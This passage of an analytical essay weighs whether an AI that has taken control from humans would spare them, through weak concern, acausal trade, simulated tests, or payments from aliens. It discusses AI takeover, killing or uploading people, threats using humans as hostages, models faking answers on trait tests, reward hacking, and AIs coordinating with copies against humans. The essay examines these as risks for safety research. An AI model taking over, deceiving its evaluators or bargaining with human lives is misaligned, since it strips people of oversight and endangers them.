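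This makes the 85% a stronger claim than it first appears, because it isn't enough for the AI to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical one without them. The AI has to either care more about humans as its wealth grows or keep to a rule against killing even when that means giving up a galaxy.

A weak preference for saving humans may also not last through a long project. Suppose saving them takes 50 separate decisions, and at each one the AI has a 90% chance of sticking to the plan. The chance that it sticks to the plan all 50 times is about 0.5%. The AI could prevent this by deciding once and committing itself, but it would have to care enough to do so.

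### Care that humans would not want

An AI might care about something close to human welfare and still give people a future they would hate. Soares compares this to people who protect nature. With enough power, they might also end wild animals' suffering and change the scenery to their taste, and what they preserved would no longer be wild. The equivalent for humans is an improved imitation of humanity. The sceptical reader imagines crude simulated people who constantly tell the AI what amazing work it is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the AI would have to care "in precisely the right way", and that this is a narrow target.

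An AI that sincerely wants to give people what they want still has to decide what that means. If it tries to satisfy a baby's preferences, it has to decide whether to let the baby grow up. If it grants adults' wishes, it may let them commit themselves forever to a foolish idea. Soares doubts that humans would do better in the AI's position. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but he would rather spend it helping the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship, which is his idea of a good life and perhaps not theirs.

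Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound more exotic than it is. If you try to help some creatures and your plan horrifies them, you try something else. You don't need a complete theory of their welfare to see that they would rather not die, and leaving them alone is always an option. Soares answered that people might accept each of a long series of small changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would warp existing humans rather than kill them.

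Christiano's rule works best when the weaker side can understand what is happening to it. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes imaginary humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the nests and spear them, sometimes after many ants have died. The ants can't object to the farms because they have no concept of a farm. In another, humans spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe but treat the anthill as sacred, so the ants stay on Earth exactly as they were. The humans in these stories really are trying to serve the ants, but a misaligned AI with only a trace of concern for humans would have less reason to serve them well.

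Greenblatt's death toll includes some of this. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them to approve of it, or uploads them when they would object on reflection. He counts them as alive if they consent to uploading or would come to accept it. But an AI could offer people a choice between a bare shelter and a life as software that is a thousand times better, and it isn't obvious that choosing the second is free consent. One reader of Redwood Research's notes suspects that many religious people would find uploading more frightening than death. For anyone who agrees, the expected toll is above 50%.

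### Alive, but with what?

In the points example, the AI gains 1,000 points from using a star itself and only 10 from letting humans have it. It might give up millions of stars to avoid killing people and still never let them have one. People would get enough to stay alive, and enough to be reasonably happy if the AI cared about that too.

An AI with slightly broader concern could easily give humans more. Greenblatt thinks that giving them a whole star after a few decades would take fewer resources than the AI would lose through the delay needed to save them in the first place. But even a star would limit them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so people confined to a tiny share of it could never become the equals of the AIs in charge. That share would also shrink in the very distant future.

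An AI could give humans some say by letting them govern themselves inside a shelter or a star system, which would take almost none of its resources. It couldn't let them decide what happened elsewhere, or switch it off, without giving up the control it had taken. It would also have a reason to interfere in their self-government, since Soares is right that people left to themselves might build a rival. One reply to him is that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, so it wouldn't need to kill anyone to be safe. Human survival would then depend on permanent guards who decided what people were allowed to build.

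## Whether trade with distant civilisations could win humanity a share

An AI in full control would have a stronger reason to spare humans if someone whose resources it couldn't seize was willing to pay for their survival. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have a motive to keep humans alive, which already allows for such payments. The sceptical reader who preferred 10% to 15% put about 1% on the AI itself caring, 1% on payment by humans in other branches of history, and the largest share, 5% to 10%, on payment by aliens.

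The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no use for humans, but it would keep them alive if that got it more paperclips than killing them. Whether trade could save humans therefore depends on who would offer paperclips in exchange for sparing them, how many they would offer, and whether the AI would expect to receive them.

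### Selling humans to aliens

The simplest case is a trade with an alien civilisation that the AI meets as it spreads through space. Suppose the aliens are too strong to conquer, and some of them would be sorry if humans had died out. They offer the AI a few planets in exchange for the humans it has preserved, and it accepts. An AI that foresees this trade has a reason to preserve humans from the start. This reasoning requires only causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects, because preserving humans makes the trade possible.

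The AI might have to wait a long time to meet a trading partner. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have reached Earth already. Even if they and the AI both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet. A forum post, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, notes that such meetings matter less to an AI that cares less about the distant future. An AI that valued each year one millionth less than the year before would value a payment 50 million years away at less than a billionth of a trillionth of the same payment today.

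A patient AI might not keep people alive either. Soares thinks it could kill everyone and store scans of their brains in case a buyer turned up. The buyers might give those people a pleasant home or want human minds for some purpose of their own. The sceptical reader also doubts there would be much demand, because kind aliens would have to want humans in particular and not be content with a trillion other happy beings instead.

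### Trade between parties who never meet

In *acausal trade*, agents who cannot communicate cooperate because each acts on its reasoning about what the other would do. The usual introduction is a game in which you and an exact copy of yourself sit in separate rooms, and each can either take $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Whatever the copy does, you are $1 better off if you take the dollar. Under causal decision theory, you should therefore take it, and you both end up with $1. But the copy reasons as you do, so if you send the $3, it will too, and you will both get $3.

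Evidential decision theory recommends sending the money, because your choice is evidence of what the copy will choose. Functional decision theory also recommends it, on the grounds that you and the copy run the same decision procedure, so you are choosing its result in both rooms.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, the essay that Matolcsi's post answers, Soares rejects some people's inference that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory would treat its makers generously. An AI using functional decision theory cooperates only when it gains by doing so. If its opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the AI betrays it, because the rock will cooperate anyway.

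Soares thinks people who release an AI usually can't tell whether it would keep a bargain. To make one, they would have to understand its mind well enough to release it only if it would keep its side. Anyone who could do that could probably build an aligned AI instead. So if anyone makes this bargain with the AI, it will have to be someone other than the people who lost control of it.

Humans who kept control of AI could trade with misaligned AIs in other branches of history to save the people there. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events at the scale of atoms split history into branches, all of them real. Suppose humans keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. The successful humans work out what the AIs in failed branches want and which of those AIs would spare people in exchange for it. They then make what those AIs want, such as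 paperclips, in their own branch. An AI in a failed branch predicts this and leaves its humans alive.

The trade works only if the AI cares about paperclips in other branches, which it will never see. It also needs a decision theory that counts benefits its choice doesn't cause. A causal decision theorist would reason that civilisations in other branches will either make the paperclips or not, whatever it does, so it would use the Earth for paperclips.

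An invented example shows the price. Take 100 equally likely branches, and suppose humans succeed in ten of them. In each of the other 90, sparing humans costs the AI a billionth of its branch's resources. The ten successful branches must make up a total of 90 billionths, or 9 billionths each. In general,

**payment per successful branch = c × (1 − a) / a**

where a is the fraction of branches that succeed and c is the cost of sparing humans in a failed one. If c is a billionth:

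| Branches in which humans succeed | What each must pay, as a share of its resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billionth |
| 10% | 9 billionths |
| 0.1% | About 1 millionth |
| One in a billion | Practically everything |

The amounts in the table only let the AI break even, so a real offer would have to be slightly higher. The table also assumes that resources spent for the AI in a successful branch are worth as much to it as the same resources in its own. If humans make paperclips half as efficiently as the AI would, they have to offer twice as much. The table further assumes that all branches have equal resources, that every successful branch gives the AI its share, and that the AIs are sure of this. If humans succeed in 10% of branches but only one in 100 of those gives anything, it has to give 900 billionths instead of 9.

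The payment needed also depends on how long sparing humans would delay the AI. Matolcsi cites a calculation by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach. Competition with expanding aliens might raise that to at most one part in 100 million. If sparing humans took a full year at that higher rate, every payment in the table would be ten times as large, and the last would be impossible.

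The AIs in failed branches may also have different goals, such as making paperclips or gold obelisks. Soares thinks survivors would have trouble working out which AI had killed people elsewhere, but they may not need to know. If the 90 AIs in the example have 90 different goals, each successful branch can put a tenth of a billionth toward each goal. Each branch still gives up 9 billionths in total, and each AI still gets its billionth from the ten branches combined. The survivors do need a good idea of the range of goals such AIs tend to have, which Matolcsi thinks they could get by simulating how the AIs came about.

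### Cooperating with strangers who think alike

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends the game with the copy to the whole universe, an idea now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe is large enough, it contains vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect one another, and some of their members make decisions much as you do. If you take their values into account, that is evidence that they take yours into account. You can all gain if each of you does favours that take little effort and matter a lot to others.

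A partner in ordinary acausal trade usually wants to verify that the other side is cooperating. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* explains that evidential cooperation doesn't need such checks, because the agent relies only on the similarity between its own decisions and other people's. This approach suits evidential decision theory best, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adds that functional decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory would also take into account the evidence an agent's decisions give about other people's.

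An AI that had taken over might therefore spare humans because distant civilisations would want it to, and expect distant agents to do something for its goals in return. Suppose it gives up one unit of value by sparing humans. Suppose also that a billion distant agents with other goals could each do it a favour worth 10 units, and that sparing humans raises the chance of each favour by one in a million. The AI can then expect to gain 10,000 units.

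However, its choice is also evidence about what AIs that share its goals will do. Suppose there are a billion such AIs, and each would also give up one unit by being generous. If its generosity raises each one's chance of being generous by one in a million too, it can expect to lose 1,000 units, and generosity is worthwhile. If it raises that chance by one in 10,000, it can expect to lose 100,000 units, and the AI should kill the humans.

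In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks this is a real problem, because an agent's decisions are plausibly much more closely correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. He doubts that evidential cooperation should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide even superintelligences. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which contributed some of the early research, says in its *Overview* of the subject that it is not currently one of the centre's priorities.

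Even an AI that accepted the argument might help someone other than humans. It would look for whatever distant agents valued most relative to the effort it had to make, and that might not be the survival of one species on one planet.

### An AI that might be in a test

Matolcsi's proposal also relies on successful humans rewarding the AI, but the AI only has to be unsure whether its takeover is real; it doesn't need an unusual decision theory. Rolf Nelson suggested something similar on a message board in 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly discusses the idea as "anthropic capture".

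In the proposal, humans who have built an aligned superintelligence and settled much of the universe simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the humans test it by watching what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people alone. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must also alter itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails gets at best a computer to run on.

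A paperclip maximiser that has just taken over doesn't know whether it is in one of these tests. If p is the chance that it is, sparing humans loses it one planet with probability 1 − p and gains it ten with probability p. It should therefore spare them if p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the example with 100 branches, p would be 50% if each of the ten successful branches ran nine simulations. Each of those branches would then give away up to 90 planets, ten times the number needed for the AI to break even. If the AI minded the delay more than the loss of a planet, the reward would have to be larger. This version suits a causal decision theorist because the simulated AI causes its own reward by sparing humans.

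Soares argued that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation of ours. It could test this by solving problems too hard for the simulators. Matolcsi agrees that present-day humans couldn't fool it. But a civilisation that had settled many galaxies might fool a young AI, and could even tamper with its thinking. An AI that started running such tests before binding itself would also fail.

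One reader objects that a victorious AI could run its own simulations, in which it rewards its younger self for ignoring humans. Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. Humans might give up ten planets to save one Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally would not give up ten to gain one.

Matolcsi admits that the proposal is a form of acausal trade and involves no trick, despite his title. It also has practical weaknesses. An AI might refuse to give up a real planet because of an argument about simulations, as some shrewd people would. It might want to do something so cruel that nobody would give it ten planets for that purpose. And it would still use nuclear weapons during the takeover if they made victory more likely, since the real universe might be at stake.

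### Whether anyone could afford it, and would want to

Soares's most important objection is that successful branches may be much rarer than our uncertainty suggests. Suppose we think alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard for a civilisation like ours. If it is easy, nearly every branch succeeds, and if it is hard, one in a trillion does, so we would put our chances at about 50%. But once an AI has taken over, we are almost certainly in the hard case, where each successful branch would have to offer about 1,000 times everything it had.

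Soares compares the luck needed to coin flips. If success would have taken 75 flips all landing the right way, only about one branch in 40 billion trillion succeeds. Even if the people in that branch spent everything they had, they would struggle to buy one star for each failed branch. If they spent a billionth of their resources on each failed branch, as in the table, a success rate of 30 flips would be enough to exhaust them.

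Matolcsi replies that we should also count branches that split off more than a few years ago. Chance events decades ago affected who was born, and the fate of civilisation must depend on that to some degree, or nobody's work on AI safety could make any real difference. Soares agrees that choosing the results of 75 coin flips 50 years in advance would very likely be enough to save humanity. But the people in a branch that split off so early are mostly strangers to us, and they have many more failed branches to rescue. Branches that split off last year contain people who remember us, but perhaps almost none of those branches succeed.

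The successful humans might also prefer to use their resources for themselves. Someone who thinks ten flourishing planets are ten times as good as one has no reason to give up ten to save one elsewhere. Matolcsi worries that he will reason this way once he is safe, so he wants to commit now. A reader compares this with a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well keep such a vow if it took only one hundred-millionth of the fortune. The reader replies that people who would use all their wealth to pursue their deepest values might consider even that a serious loss.

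Not everyone needs to agree, though. Greenblatt points out that a tiny fraction of the beings with power could pay for everyone, and some of them might be aliens more competent than humans. The AI must find their promise believable, but it needn't be certain of it. If it gave them a 50% chance of keeping their word, it would just need twice the payment.

After a private discussion with Matolcsi about a possible bet, Soares withdrew some of his objections. He accepted that rescuers would not have to pick out our exact civilisation from all imaginable ones, and that the share of aliens who would help because of a bargain rather than on a whim isn't vanishingly small. But he still thinks the most likely rescuers are aliens with purposes of their own, and that any future they gave us would more often be strange than pleasant.

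### How payment invites threats

If distant civilisations would give up resources to keep humans safe, somebody could also try to profit by endangering humans. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat against whoever cares about them, or in exchange for something from another power. He thinks this would probably be worse than death for the people harmed.

Whether an AI is trading or making a threat depends on what it would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. It is trading if it would have killed humans for their planet's resources and accepts a payment to leave them alone, but it is making a threat if it hurts them only because somebody might pay it to stop. Soares expects agents with a good decision theory to refuse threats, since giving in would encourage more of them. Matolcsi's proposal therefore never punishes an AI that fails the test.

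Such a policy may not prevent every disaster. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that very intelligent agents can still end up in conflict, which both may regret even if each had good reason to take the risk given what it knew. The post also doubts that agents with acausal decision theories necessarily gain more resources than others, so we can't assume that the AI that takes over will use such a theory. One reader of Matolcsi's post finds acausal trade so frightening that they think people should promise only to consider his scheme later. This weaker promise would leave people free to refuse if the scheme turned out to attract threats.

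### Traits to prefer in an AI that may escape

Lukas Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that trade with distant civilisations would lead an AI to treat humans well after a takeover. In 2024 he listed traits that developers could try to give an AI in case they failed to align it, though he considers all of these much worse than aligning it.

One trait on his list is a lack of spite, where spite means a desire to frustrate what others want. Human sadism shows that such desires can arise without anyone planning them. A spiteful AI might refuse a payment it would otherwise accept, or enjoy carrying out a threat. A mild wish to retaliate might be acceptable if it discouraged bad behaviour without making conflicts worse.

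It also helps if the AI has diminishing returns to resources, because an easily satisfied AI has less reason to seize everything and is easier to bargain with. Matolcsi would ask much more of an AI that cares mainly about its own survival. In the simulations he proposes, such an AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, but would have a 50% chance if it merely left people alone and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them.

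Finnveden also suggests giving AIs a decision theory that favours cooperation, such as evidential decision theory, and some concern for humans getting what they want. That concern would protect people if no one offered the AIs anything in exchange for their safety. In *Implications of ECL*, he guesses that evidential cooperation makes it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to influence how AIs treat alien civilisations, because those aliens might then do more for our values. He finds it much harder to say which changes to a misaligned AI's values would be good on balance.

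These traits can also conflict with one another or with safety before a takeover. An evidential reasoner might spare humans for the sake of distant strangers, but it might also coordinate with its own copies against humans without communicating. A reader of the proposal to satisfy AI preferences that take few resources to fulfil suggested an impatient AI that wants a tungsten cube to stay on an executive's desk and values each year about 21% less than the last. Such an AI would have little reason to conquer galaxies, but if it took over anyway, nothing aliens offered in 50 million years would interest it.

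Finnveden argues that training might instil some of these traits even after failing to produce an aligned AI, because some traits may be easier to instil than others. Developers might fail to make an AI reliably accept correction but still keep it from becoming spiteful, for instance by not training it only on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He wants researchers to vary the training data and methods and measure how a model's character changes. Perez and colleagues had already done some of this by testing how a model's inclinations vary with its size and with training on human feedback.

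A more recent proposal applies similar thinking to AIs still under human control. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers prepare a fairly harmless motive that works like a dam's spillway. If they reward the wrong behaviour, training would strengthen that motive instead of a dangerous one. They could then satisfy the motive when they deploy the model. Mallen followed this with early-stage experiments in May 2026.

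Even if such training works in the laboratory, developers can't rehearse a real takeover. Finnveden warns that a little extra training may only change how a model behaves in the situations they can test, while large differences in design or early training data are more likely to change its character deeply. He suggests training several models in different ways as a last resort, and deploying the one that scores best on these traits. He expects this would always carry a high risk of failure, partly because the models might know what the tests were for and fake the right answers.

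## How much a small share of the future would be worth

If humans get a billionth of the resources within the AIs' reach, through kindness or trade, that share might be worth little compared with what they lost, or it might provide nearly everything anyone could want, depending on what makes a future valuable.

### What a billionth contains

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilisation setting out from Earth today could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, the limit is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A billionth of that is about 20 galaxies, with 1 trillion to 100 trillion stars. If the eight billion people now alive shared those stars equally, each would get between 125 and 12,500 of them.

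The solar system alone is a much smaller prize. Ord gives figures for the power available at each scale, which make the comparison easy:

| What humans hold | Power available | Share of the whole | Multiple of humanity's current power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | About 17,000 |
| The Sun's entire output | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 10⁻²⁰ | About 33 trillion |
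| A billionth of the affectable universe | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 10⁻⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁴ |

A billionth is therefore 100 billion times the Sun's output. That equals the output of the Milky Way, which is much brighter than an average galaxy. It could also last longer, since the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, while the Earth will probably stay habitable for only about another billion.

It also matters which galaxies humans hold, because within about 150 billion years the expansion of space will cut off each group of galaxies from every other. Humans could stay in contact across 20 of the 55 galaxies in our own group, but not across 20 galaxies scattered among different groups.

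These figures assume travel at close to the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, only a thousandth as much matter is within reach, and a billionth of that matter would be a fiftieth of a galaxy. The figures also assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, which Ord describes as the most widely accepted model but not settled science.

### What the same share is worth on different views

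One view is that value rises in proportion to resources, because resources support lives and twice as many good lives are twice as good. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains that the stakes of the far future look astronomical mainly because so many individuals might live in it. Bostrom has estimated that settling other star systems could support about 10³⁵ human lives. A billionth of that is 10²⁶, or 10 billion times as many lives as humanity could expect from another billion years on Earth. But on this view, getting only that billionth would still mean losing 99.9999999% of the possible value.

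On this view, a guaranteed billionth of the future is worth no more than raising the chance of getting all of it by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Ord estimates that delaying setting out by only about five years would lose the same share. He thinks a civilisation could sensibly wait millions of years if the wait noticeably improved its chance of success.

Another view is that value levels off. A simple formula for this is

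**value = x / (x + k)**

where x is the human share and k is the share that would provide half of all the value there is to have. Someone might set k at the Sun's output, on the grounds that one star could support a rich and varied civilisation. Someone else might set it at a millionth of everything.

A third view counts only people now alive, so what matters is whether they survive and live long, free and comfortable lives. A billionth share would give each of them more than 12 Suns' worth of power, which would be hard to use up even in a very long life.

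| What humans keep | Value rises in line with resources | Levels off, k = the Sun's output | Levels off, k = a millionth | Only people now alive count, and all live well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solar system | Practically 0 | 50% | Practically 0 | Nearly 100% |
| A billionth | 0.0000001% | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | Nearly 100% |
| A fifth | 20% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

So diminishing returns make a small share valuable only if value starts to level off early enough. It is also unclear what should level off. If it is the total value in the universe, and our biosphere is one of very many, that total may already be so large that anything we add falls on the flat part of the curve. A billionth of our resources would then add roughly a billionth as much value as all of them would, as on the first view.

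The last column is also too optimistic as a forecast. Greenblatt expects that, on average, about half of all people would die in an AI takeover, so the figure should be nearer 50% before anyone knows who will survive.

These views lead to different choices. Suppose people could choose between a guaranteed billionth of the future's resources and a 1% chance of getting all of them, with everyone dying if they lost. Anyone who values resources in proportion to their quantity should take the gamble, which is 10 million times as good. With k at a millionth, the gamble is still about ten times as good. But anyone who sets k at the Sun's output, or who cares only about people now alive, should take the guaranteed billionth.

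### Whether a comfortable, tiny future is a win

The same disagreement came up over a question Yudkowsky posted on the prediction market Manifold, which asked what the reason would be if advanced AI had an okay outcome. He defined "okay" as at least 20% of the maximum attainable value. One reader asked why 20% should count as okay and 0.00002% should not. An AI might keep most of the universe and leave humanity to live on that tiny fraction, which the reader expected to feel great.

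If value is proportional to resources, 0.00002% is about 4,000 galaxies. Another reader thought that even a perfected human civilisation of hundreds of galaxies was not obviously a defeat. This reader found it disingenuous to warn people that AI will probably turn out badly for humans while counting such a civilisation among the bad outcomes.

Others defended the threshold, arguing that 20% and 0.00002% of the future both feel infinite to us now, but people living with the smaller amount might feel the difference. They could be like someone who learns that their life could have been a million times better, and that somebody else decided it was good enough. The reply was that surviving Russian roulette is an okay outcome, even if the lottery ticket in your other hand doesn't win.

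The person who discovers the better life and the roulette player can both be right about the same future, because the first compares it with the best that could have happened and the second compares it with death. Yudkowsky called his own figure "arbitrary and personal", and said that much below 20% he would want to keep looking for something better.

Yudkowsky's threshold also refers to value, so it means a fifth of all galaxies only if value is proportional to resources. One participant felt that the gap between extinction and a millionth of the universe was bigger than the gap between a millionth and a fifth. In the formula above, that implies a k below about a millionth, and a share just over one four-millionth could then pass Yudkowsky's test. But someone with a k just below a millionth would still value a billionth at only about 0.1%, so people who would be content with thousands of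 galaxies can't assume they would be content with 20.

### What humans would otherwise have achieved

All these percentages compare a small share with the best possible future, which humans might not achieve even if they kept control. Forethought's "Better Futures" series argues that futures under human direction probably vary greatly in value. Humanity might survive but achieve only a fraction of the value it could have.

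Suppose that fraction is a tenth on average, so that *G*, the value of the future after a successful correction, is 0.1. A takeover that left humans a billionth of the universe would then lose about 0.1 instead of about 1. But the billionth would still be worth very little compared with the whole, because humans who would use the whole universe only a tenth as well as they could would probably use a billionth of it no better. The takeover would still destroy almost everything they were going to achieve, which is enough for an existential catastrophe on Greaves's measure.

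The argument is also weaker for people who think value levels off early. To them, an ordinary decent civilisation is already close to the best possible, so *G* is high unless the future is cruel. An average of a tenth might also mean a one in ten chance of an excellent future, and humans can try to improve those odds while they remain in control.

A separate essay from Forethought considers handing control to AIs that pursue what is good. The default future is likely to be far from the best, so a handover only has to beat that default to be worthwhile. The essay suggests a possible deal in which current human values govern nearby space and AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as they can. Humans would have a small share of the future in that case too, but hardly any value would be lost. The deal requires AIs that know and want what is good, and a model that falsifies its reports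 gives little reason to expect such AIs.

Some of the future's value may survive human extinction, because another civilisation could take our place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Preventing human extinction might therefore be worth, say, 75% less than it would be if space otherwise stayed empty. After an AI takeover, however, the AIs could occupy the space themselves and keep others out. If their civilisation were worthless, the takeover could be a greater loss than a nuclear war that killed everyone but left room for another civilisation.

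### Whether the AIs' own future could be good

AIs that took over would probably build a growing civilisation. MacAskill points out that anyone who calls the takeover a long-term loss must judge that civilisation to be worse than one under human control.

In 2018, Christiano considered when it might be reasonable to let an unaligned AI have the universe. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by building unaligned AI. He said further thought might move the figure to 0% or more than 90%.

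If the 25% figure is right and value is proportional to resources, the AIs' part of the future is worth 250 million times as much as a one-billionth human share. Someone who holds that view should care much more about what the AIs do with their part than about the size of the human share.

Christiano distinguishes AIs that can suffer or enjoy life from AIs that want good things. He thinks the long run depends mostly on what AIs want, because that determines what they build. If an AI pursued some other goal and happened to create conscious beings, he would expect little value, since nobody would be trying to make those beings' lives go well. An AI that wanted only high scores, as the model in the opening case might, could fill galaxies with whatever produced them.

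Christiano's own example of a possible good successor is quite unlike a commercial model. People would simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. They would have evolved under pressures like ours, so they might value similar things. Christiano calls the plan implausible, and one critic doubted that anyone could predict their behaviour well enough.

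*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more hopeful about ordinary misaligned AIs. It argues that people expect so little value from them partly because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Even if humans are certain to be conscious and AIs are only 70% likely to be, AIs could still produce as much value, because they might have richer experiences or care more about total welfare than most humans do. The essay tentatively concludes that alignment work may be about neutral for someone who counts only total welfare, but finds it clearly good for anyone who cares about people now alive or about preserving the human species.

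Critics reply that most future beings will probably exist because somebody wanted them to, rather than as a by-product of economic activity. Humans who reflected carefully might use much of their wealth to create good lives, and it is less clear why a misaligned AI would. People with an aligned AI could also study which successors would be worthy and hand over control later, a choice they would not have if they accidentally lost control to whatever AI they happened to build.

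Human control doesn't guarantee that AIs themselves fare well. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. If AIs can suffer, a future with obedient AIs and careless owners could have a low or even negative *G*.

### Futures worse than an empty universe

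An AI-run future could also have negative value, most obviously if the AI were spiteful or carried out a threat against people to make its later threats credible.

Suffering could also spread without anyone wanting it. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. If it is the simplest way to do that, an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of robots or programs that feel it. Nobody knows which systems can suffer, but the simpler they can be, the more likely an AI is to create them by accident.

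Partial concern for humans has dangers of its own. One of Christiano's readers argued that an AI that wanted to preserve the human species but shared no other human value would be much worse than extinction in a nuclear war. Another answered that the most efficient way to preserve people would be to keep them unconscious in sealed containers, which would be worth roughly nothing but would not be torture.

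People also disagree about how bad these futures are. One reader whose ethics focus on suffering would be happy with an AI-run universe as long as it didn't contain much more suffering. Another was unsure, but thought that even a future with trillions of people in extreme pain might be better than extinction.

A simple comparison shows when avoiding such a future matters more than winning a small share. Let *s* be the value of the share and *B* the distance of the bad future below zero. One policy raises the chance of the share by *p*, and another lowers the chance of the bad future by *q*. The second policy does more good if

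**q × B > p × s**

Suppose value is proportional to resources, so a billionth of the future's resources is worth a billionth as much as the best future. Suppose also that the bad future is only a thousandth as bad as the best future is good. Then lowering the chance of the bad future by one in a million is worth as much as raising the chance of getting that billionth from zero to one. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* accordingly includes preventing "actively terrible values" among the aims worth pursuing even for AIs that humans fail to control.

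If value levels off early, *s* may be close to 1, and winning the share can matter as much as avoiding the bad future. But some people think that extra happiness eventually adds little and that extra suffering always counts in full. On that view, *B* could be far greater than 1, and avoiding the bad future would again matter more.

The choice is closer for somebody who cares only about people now alive. Suppose this person thinks that, compared with death, lasting torture is ten times as bad as comfortable survival is good. Developers offer to train an AI to care slightly about humans, which would raise the chance of comfortable survival by 20 percentage points. The training might also raise the chance of torture, because the AI might care in the wrong way or use people as hostages. If it would raise that chance by more than 2 points, the person should refuse.
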